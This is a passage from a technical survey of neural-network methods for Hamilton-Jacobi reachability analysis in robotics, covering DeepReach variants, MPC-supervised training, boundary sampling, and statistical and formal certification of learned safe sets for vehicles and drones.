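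This change doesn't make training reliable. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) tested DeepReach with the exact final condition on a drone that moves only up and down and must avoid the floor and the ceiling. The problem's three variables are height, vertical speed and a constant that sets the strength of the motor. The network classified far too many states as safe, and its mean squared error was 7.81. The two-aircraft game also has three variables but didn't cause this problem, so the number of variables doesn't reliably predict how hard a problem will be.

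### Adding approximate solutions

According to Feng, Qiu and Bansal, the equation alone gives a weak training signal, and a network can have a low loss while being far from the true solution. They therefore also train the network on approximate values of V from model predictive control (MPC), which simulates many possible control sequences and keeps the best.

For a random state and starting time, their program tries 100 random variations of a control sequence and keeps the one whose lowest l is highest. It repeats this ten times, each time varying the best sequence so far. The lowest l along the final trajectory becomes the label, or training example, for that state. Later points on the trajectory provide more labels without another search, so 300 starting states gave about 10,000 labels in one second. Apart from time-step errors, a label can be too low but not too high, because no control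 sequence does better than the optimal one.

The network first trains on the labels alone, then on the labels and the equation together, working backwards in time as before. After every 0.2 seconds of horizon, the program uses the network to compute new labels, so that MPC never has to search far ahead. The original loss treats errors in both directions as equally bad, a weakness that *ConDR* (2026) also points out. To address this, a final phase makes the penalty for marking an unsafe state as safe 100 times the penalty for other errors.

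The table compares DeepReach with and without the labels. Both versions use the exact final condition. For the first three systems, the percentages are the share of the state space that a statistical test could certify as safe. For the last system, they are the share of the true reachable tube that the method recovered.

| System | State dimension | Without labels | With labels | Training time with labels |
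|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 3, including the motor constant | 0% | 24.6% (true safe share 26.2%) | 0.1 hours |
| Racing car, one-tenth scale | 7 | 0% | 76.1% | 5 hours |
| Quadrotor avoiding a cylinder | 13 | 71.3% | 93.7% | 3 hours |
| Publisher-subscriber system | 40 | 38.2% | 97.1% | 2.8 hours |

The labels can't replace the equation, since a network trained only on 15 million MPC labels for the quadrotor reached just 43.0%. Working backwards in time was essential. Without it, the certified share fell to zero for both the quadrotor and the racing car. The seven-variable car also took longer to train than the 13-variable quadrotor, which supports the view that training time depends more on the complexity of the solution than on dimension.

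The 40-dimensional result is less impressive than it sounds, because one variable influences the other 39, which don't influence each other. The system therefore splits into two-variable subsystems, which Feng, Qiu and Bansal used to obtain the true answer. Like the six-dimensional aircraft game, the test shows that a network can find simple structure without being given it in advance.

The method as published doesn't handle disturbances. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes an extension that does, called MPC-guided Adversarial DeepReach. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) lists quick solutions of a linear version of the problem as another source of labels. These labels are only as useful as the linear model is accurate.

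Reach-avoid problems may need such help even more. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), which deals with spacecraft docking, reports that the nested minimum and maximum in the reach-avoid equation leave almost no training signal over most of the state space.

### Sampling where safety is decided

Most uniformly sampled states are obviously safe or obviously bound to fail. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) concentrate instead on trajectories that only just stay safe. Such a trajectory touches the edge of the permitted region, for example the edge of a road, while moving parallel to it, because moving outwards would take it out of the region.

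The procedure finds points on the edge where the vehicle can be moving in this way. It then follows the equations of optimal control backwards in time from each point to trace the boundary of the reachable tube. In the experiments, 60% of the samples came from these trajectories, with random sideways shifts of up to 10 centimetres so that they fell on both sides of the boundary.

Dallas and colleagues tested this on a racing-car model with eight state variables. After 30,000 rounds of training, a two-layer network trained with the method had a failure rate of 0.30, compared with 0.66 for uniform sampling near the road edge. The difference was smaller for a three-layer network, 0.45 against 0.50, and longer training narrowed the gap further. The method is therefore most useful when computing time or data is limited.

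They compared the safe sets with a "ground truth" that was itself a larger DeepReach network trained for longer, so the results need cautious interpretation. A test with a real car is more convincing. The safety controller corrected a human driver's steering and torque on an oval track, taking about 3 milliseconds per decision, and kept the car within the road edges.

### When the best input has no formula

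DeepReach evaluates the Hamiltonian H at every sample, which requires finding the best control and the worst disturbance. If these inputs enter the dynamics linearly and each has fixed limits, the optimal value of each input is one of its limits, determined by the sign of its coefficient in H. But if a vehicle slows down when it turns sharply, or wind acts through a nonlinear drag force, a program has to search for the optimal inputs numerically.

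The search creates a second difficulty, because ordinary training would need to calculate how the search's result changes with every network parameter. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, prove that this calculation is unnecessary. A slight change in the parameters may shift the optimal inputs, but this shift has no first-order effect on H, even if the inputs are at their limits. The program can therefore treat the inputs it finds as constants. The proof assumes that the optimal pair of inputs is unique and that it doesn't matter which side chooses first.

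On a two-variable pursuit game, the volume error was 0.11%. In the six-variable aircraft game, with an evader that slows down as it turns, the result closely matched a grid solution in relative coordinates. Li and colleagues also tested a quadrotor that had to reach a target in wind without hitting the ground or tipping over. From 922 starting states where the network predicted success, the quadrotor succeeded 837 times, crashed 71 times and ran out of time 14 times. Most of the failures were close to the predicted boundary, but 34 were not.

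Their largest test is a 50-variable system made up of 25 pursuit games that don't affect each other, so decomposition could solve it exactly on two-dimensional grids. The network's predictions agreed with simulation for 96.4% of the states it classified as safe and 85.4% of those it classified as unsafe. These networks used tanh activations, which suggests that sine activations are not essential once other parts of the training have changed.

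### Training without value gradients

Training can also avoid value gradients altogether. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) use the relation between V now and V one short time step later, from which the reachability equation is derived. If the time step stays finite, this relation contains no derivatives.

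To find the best inputs, the program sets each one to its upper and then its lower limit, simulates a step and compares the values. This takes two evaluations per input, however many state variables there are. Tomlin's group had used a similar idea before DeepReach in *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (Rubies-Royo, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2018). They trained networks to choose between the two limits and didn't store V. Their method took 30 minutes on a four-variable vehicle, compared with three days for a grid, and about an hour on systems with six and seven variables.

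Feng, Sahin and colleagues train one network for V and another for the inputs. They also divide the horizon into windows, each with its own networks. After training a window's networks, they freeze them and use them as the final condition for the window before it.

Their first comparison is a version of the narrow-passage problem with an eight-second horizon, in which one car must give way early. With the new method, both cars reached their goals safely in 99.7% of simulations from ordinary traffic positions, compared with 2.5% for DeepReach with MPC labels. On a 13-variable quadrotor that has to fly through a gate, only the new method produced a safe set with any part that passed a statistical test. Feng and Bansal worked on both methods, so the older one's poor results are probably not due to unfamiliarity with it.

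On publisher-subscriber systems with 40 and 80 variables, the two methods were about equally accurate, with mean squared errors of 0.023 and 0.026 in 80 dimensions. The new method therefore seems to help more with long horizons and sharp-edged safe sets than with high dimension itself. It requires inputs to enter the dynamics linearly, and it considers only inputs at their limits, which are not always optimal in discrete time.

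Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, also train on simulated values instead of value gradients, using a separate network for each moment in time. They independently tested the earlier methods too. On the vertical drone, 81% of the states that the original DeepReach called safe were unsafe, even at its best learning rate (the size of the training steps). The figure was 1.4% with MPC labels and 0.06% with Contract2Reach.

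In 40 dimensions, DeepReach with MPC labels agreed best overall with the true safe set. But its boundary had the wrong number of curves in 72% of the two-dimensional slices that Lee and colleagues examined, compared with 27% for Contract2Reach. A computed safe set can therefore have a small error in total volume but large errors at the boundary, where the safety controller has to act.

### Reinforcement learning

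Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, and it can work with a simulator whose equations nobody has written down. Its standard methods maximise a sum of rewards, whereas safety depends on the worst moment. Fisac, Tomlin and colleagues adapted it to reachability in 2019 by discounting the future, which makes training more stable but changes the value function. As Lee and colleagues explain, a discount factor close to one gives more accurate values but less stability. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid part of this trade-off by multiplying the target function at each moment by a positive discount. This changes the size of V but not its sign, so the reachable set stays the same. An adversary adds a further difficulty because the controller, the disturbance and the value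 estimate all change during training, and each depends on the others. In the tests by Feng, Sahin and colleagues, one reinforcement-learning method succeeded in 3.5% of narrow-passage runs. Another, used for the quadrotor gate, classified two-thirds of the state space as safe, but its controller failed from every starting state they tried.

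## Checking and correcting a learned safe set

A network can be accurate on average and still give an unsafe state a positive value. DeepReach's loss is an average over random samples, so large errors at a few states hardly change it. A grid solver makes errors too, but they shrink in a known way as the grid gets finer. Nobody knows in advance where a network is wrong or by how much, so the learned safe set loses the worst-case guarantee.

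If the network marks an unsafe state as safe, the safety controller may take over when no control can prevent a crash, which breaks the guarantee. Marking a safe state as unsafe only reduces performance, because the controller steps in too early. A correction could eliminate the first error by marking every state unsafe, so to be useful it must also keep as much of the safe set as possible.

Below, V is the true value function and W is the network's estimate of it. W(x) with no time argument is the estimate at the start of the horizon.

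### An error margin from simulation

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, test the network's values against its own controller. If W(x) is positive, that controller should keep the system out of the target set from x. A simulation gives J(x), the lowest l along the resulting trajectory. If J(x) is zero or negative, the network has failed at x, either because the state is truly unsafe or because the controller is poor. The error margin δ is the highest value that the network gives to any such state:

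δ = max of W(x) over all states x with J(x) ≤ 0

Only states with W(x) > δ then count as safe. By the definition of δ, the learned controller never fails from these states. It may not be the best controller, but a state is safe if at least one controller avoids failure from it.

Computing δ exactly would mean checking every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate it. Their program simulates a batch of random states and sets δ to the highest W among the failures. It then draws a new batch from the states above δ and repeats until a batch has no failures, usually within three or four rounds.

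They first tried this on a car avoiding a round obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres, using a deliberately undertrained network. The margin was 0.37 metres, more than the obstacle's radius. Most of the errors were at headings near 180 degrees, but a single margin shrinks the safe set at every heading. Sorting the states into ten groups by predicted error, each with its own margin, recovered 35% more safe volume. A fully trained network needed a margin of −0.0016. This was negative because the network was slightly too cautious, so the correction enlarged the safe set.

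The correction therefore removed no safe volume from the fully trained network's set. It removed 10% when the same car had to reach a goal and 26% for three cars avoiding each other, a problem with nine variables. Of a million further simulations started in the corrected nine-variable set, about five failed.

### How many simulations are enough

Suppose an engineer fixes the margin in advance and draws N independent random states from the set above it. If a share ε of that set were unsafe under the learned controller, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.1% and N = 13,809, this is just under one in a million. If 13,809 simulations show no failure, the engineer can reject a failure rate above 0.1%, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of doing so wrongly. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of state variables, so the test works even for systems with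 too many dimensions to solve on a grid.

Lin and Bansal derive their guarantee from scenario optimization. This technique takes a condition that should hold at infinitely many points, imposes it at a finite random sample, and bounds the probability that a new point violates it. Their rule for the batch size is

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

where β is the permitted probability that the guarantee is wrong. With ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. Because the program repeats the test until a batch passes, a bad set gets several chances to pass by luck. The large batch leaves ample room for this, since a set with a failure rate above 0.1% would pass any one batch with a probability of only about 10⁻³³.

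This version certifies a set only if the last batch has no failures at all, so one stray error can force a large margin. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow k failures among N simulations, provided that

the sum over i from 0 to k of C(N,i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε. Setting k = 0 gives the simple case above.

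Conformal prediction leads to the same inequality. It scores each held-out example and uses the ranking of those scores to bound the score of a new example drawn in the same way. Here the score is −J(x), so a high score means failure. Lin and Bansal prove that the standard "split" form of conformal prediction always reduces to scenario optimization, so an engineer gains nothing by running both. Feng and colleagues used this test to obtain the certified shares they report for DeepReach with MPC labels.

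Allowing a few failures can make the certified set much larger. In the nine-variable problem, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81 of the state space. Lin and Bansal also retrain the network on simulated values of J, weighting errors in the dangerous direction a thousand times as heavily as other errors. The table gives the certified volume before and after retraining, for a failure rate of at most 0.01%.

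| Problem | State dimension | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 78.2% | 80.0% |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 33.4% | 36.6% |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0% | 19% |

### Rare states, repeated tests and disturbances

The guarantee covers a state drawn at random from the certified set, not every state in it, and a vehicle doesn't visit states at random. If the safety controller takes over only at the edge of the set, the states near the edge matter most, and errors are also most likely there. If the edge region makes up 1% of the volume, an overall failure rate of 0.1% allows a failure rate of 10% in that region.

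The formula also assumes that the engineer didn't choose the margin by looking at the same simulations. An engineer who tries 100 margins and keeps the one that certifies the most volume has run 100 tests, each of which could pass by luck. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) treats the choice as a multiple-testing problem and obtains a guarantee that holds for all the candidate margins at once. The simplest correction divides β by the number of margins. For 100 margins, this raises the number of simulations per margin from 13,809 to 18,412, an increase of only about a third.

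A more serious gap is that neither of Lin and Bansal's papers includes disturbances, and both leave the worst case to future work. A simulation with wind or a pursuer needs a rule for choosing the disturbance, and the obvious rule is to choose the worst one according to the gradient of W. But if that gradient is wrong, the simulated disturbance can be weaker than the true worst case, and a poor controller can pass the test. The result would then hold only for disturbances chosen by that rule.

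Muenprasitivej and Aksaray avoid finding the worst disturbance. They assume a known limit r(s) on how far any permitted disturbance can push the vehicle off its undisturbed path by time s. They then simulate without disturbances and require the path to clear every obstacle by at least r(s). In a wind of up to 0.1 metres per second, for example, the path needs half a metre of clearance after five seconds. This covers all permitted disturbances, but it's conservative because it ignores the vehicle's ability to correct its course. Over long horizons, the required clearance could use up most of the safe set. Their robot also has only three state variables.

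### Why a small loss gives no bound

Ideally, a mathematical guarantee would come from the training loss. In *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hofgard (2024) proved that if the loss of a sequence of networks tends to zero, their largest error on any bounded region also tends to zero. This justifies training on the equation, but real training stops at some positive loss, and the theorem doesn't bound the error at that loss. Such a bound would need a rate of convergence, which Hofgard leaves to future work.

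The theorem also requires the largest error in the equation to tend to zero, while DeepReach minimises an average. A small example shows why this matters. A point falls towards the floor at speed 1 and can only steer sideways, at a speed of up to 1:

x' = u

y' = −1

The target function is the height, l = y. Steering can't stop the fall, so the true value is V = y + t, the height minus the time remaining. Now consider

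W(x,y,t) = y − min(−t, |x|)

This function equals l at t = 0 and satisfies the reachability equation everywhere except along the creases at x = 0 and |x| = −t, where random samples almost never land. But with two seconds left, a point at x = 0 and height 1 has W = 1 and so counts as safe, even though it will hit the floor in one second and its true value is −1.

A smooth network would have to round off the creases. Along x = 0 this leaves an error of 1 in the equation, but only in a strip that can be as thin as the network can represent. The average loss can therefore be close to zero while W is wrong by 2. W is also wrong in the dangerous direction, above V, and this follows from a general result. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that, without disturbances, a function is never below V if it has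 bounded slope, meets the final condition and satisfies the equation almost everywhere.

Hofgard further trained a DeepReach network, already trained on the two-aircraft game, to reduce the largest sampled error. About five minutes of this training visibly improved the unsafe region for aircraft meeting head-on, where the original network was poor. Sampling can still miss a thin strip of states where the error is larger. The theorem also assumes that V is differentiable everywhere, but it often isn't where two escape routes are equally good.

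Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, do obtain a bound for a positive loss. If the final condition is off by at most ε₁ and the equation by at most ε₂ at every state and time, then

|W(x,t) − V(x,t)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ · (−t)

In the falling-point example, ε₂ is 1 and two seconds remain, so the bound is 2, which equals the error. To establish ε₁ and ε₂, a solver searches the whole continuous region for a violation. If it finds one, the network trains on more samples near that point and the search starts again. If the solver proves there is none, the bound holds for every state. These searches are slow and may never finish, and the paper's worked case has only two state variables.

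*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024), from Tomlin's group, also gives guarantees without a failure probability. The method limits how fast the learned value function can change and certifies the set after training, either around the current state in real time or over the whole set beforehand. Li, Lee and colleagues tested it on a racing drone with 12 state variables and on a simulated highway problem with ten.

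### Learning from the safe side

A different approach is to train the network so that its remaining errors are conservative. *ConDR* does this by aiming for a subsolution of the reachability equation, which is a function that satisfies

W ≤ l and dW/dt + H ≥ 0

at every state and time, with H computed from the gradient of W. A subsolution drops the exact solution's requirement that one of these be an equality at each point. The second inequality means that some control can stop W from falling along the trajectory, whatever the disturbance does. Since l is never below W, a system that starts with W above zero never enters the target set. A subsolution is therefore never above V, and its unsafe set contains the true one.

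A very negative constant is also a subsolution but is useless, so ConDR needs a subsolution that is as high as possible. The network's formula subtracts a positive amount from l before the end of the horizon, so the first inequality always holds. For the second, the loss penalises values of dW/dt + H below a small margin ε, which leaves room for training errors. Another term in the loss pushes one of the two inequalities towards equality to keep W from becoming too low.

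By the main theorem, the exact solution of the equation with this margin is never above V and is below it by at most ε times the remaining time. For the trained network, there is only a conditional result. If dW/dt + H is never below −δ, then marking all states with W ≤ δT as unsafe, where T is the length of the horizon, covers the whole true unsafe set. The condition has to hold everywhere, but δ is estimated from 200,000 samples so that the condition holds at 99% of them. The falling-point function could pass that test with δ = 0, since its violations can occupy far less than 1% of the space. As the paper notes, the estimate is not a formal certificate.

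In experiments, ConDR reduced the dangerous error of marking unsafe states as safe, but it marked more safe states as unsafe. In the two-aircraft game with six variables, the share of unsafe states marked safe fell from 1.23% with DeepReach to 0.06% with ConDR, while the share of safe states marked unsafe rose from 0.32% to 0.65%. In relative coordinates, the dangerous errors fell from 0.22% to 0.09%, and the share of safe states marked unsafe rose from 0.59% to 0.71%.

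Raising the threshold at which DeepReach classifies a state as safe achieves part of this gain without new training. When both methods were adjusted to miss at most 1% of unsafe states, ConDR's unsafe region was slightly smaller than DeepReach's with three variables (8.82% of the space against 9.00%) but not with six (7.63% against 7.60%).

The controllers improved less than the sets. In the six-variable game, with an adversary taken from a separate DeepReach network, the collision rate for flights that started from truly safe states fell from 9.8% to 7.8%. Too few states were misclassified to explain that many collisions, and inaccurate gradients are a likelier cause. In the nine-variable problem, which has no adversary, the collision rate fell from 12.6% to 4.2%, although a collision may have been unavoidable from some of those starting states.

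Jang and Xiao also train a network towards subsolutions, for robots that face changing obstacles, and report near-zero collisions for a simple car. They too train the network to be conservative but don't claim to have proved that it is.

### Starting a grid solver from the network

Bansal and Tomlin proposed another way to recover a guarantee in the DeepReach paper, using the learned function as the starting point for a grid solver. This is a form of warm-starting, which replaces the usual starting function l with an approximate solution k. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, including Bansal and Tomlin, proved two results about warm-starting for an infinite horizon in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019).

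First, the final result is never above the true value, whatever k is. The solver begins by replacing k with the smaller of k and l, so it effectively starts at or below the usual starting point, and a lower start can't lead to a higher result. Second, if k is at or above the true value everywhere, the result is exact. The solver therefore completely corrects an over-optimistic network, which is the dangerous kind. If k is too low, the solver may get stuck below the true value. Herbert and colleagues found it hard to make this happen, and even a start made of random circles led to the right answer.

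An engineer can stop the solver at any time if it started at or below the true value, because every intermediate result is then conservative. If the starting values were over-optimistic, intermediate results can still mark unsafe states as safe, and the guarantee applies only once the values have converged.

The paper's largest test is a ten-variable quadrotor whose mass and wind limits increase in flight. Warm-starting the solver from the solution for the old conditions took 2.8 hours, compared with about 3.7 hours from scratch. When the mass and wind limits decreased instead, both methods took almost the same time, and in some two-variable tests warm-starting was slower.

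These computations were possible only because the quadrotor decomposes into small subsystems. Starting from a good function doesn't make the grid smaller. A grid for the 13-variable quadrotor used to test DeepReach would take 80 terabytes even with ten points per variable. Warm-starting can therefore correct a learned safe set only when the system, or each subsystem it decomposes into, is small enough for a grid, and a grid solver can handle those systems without a network.
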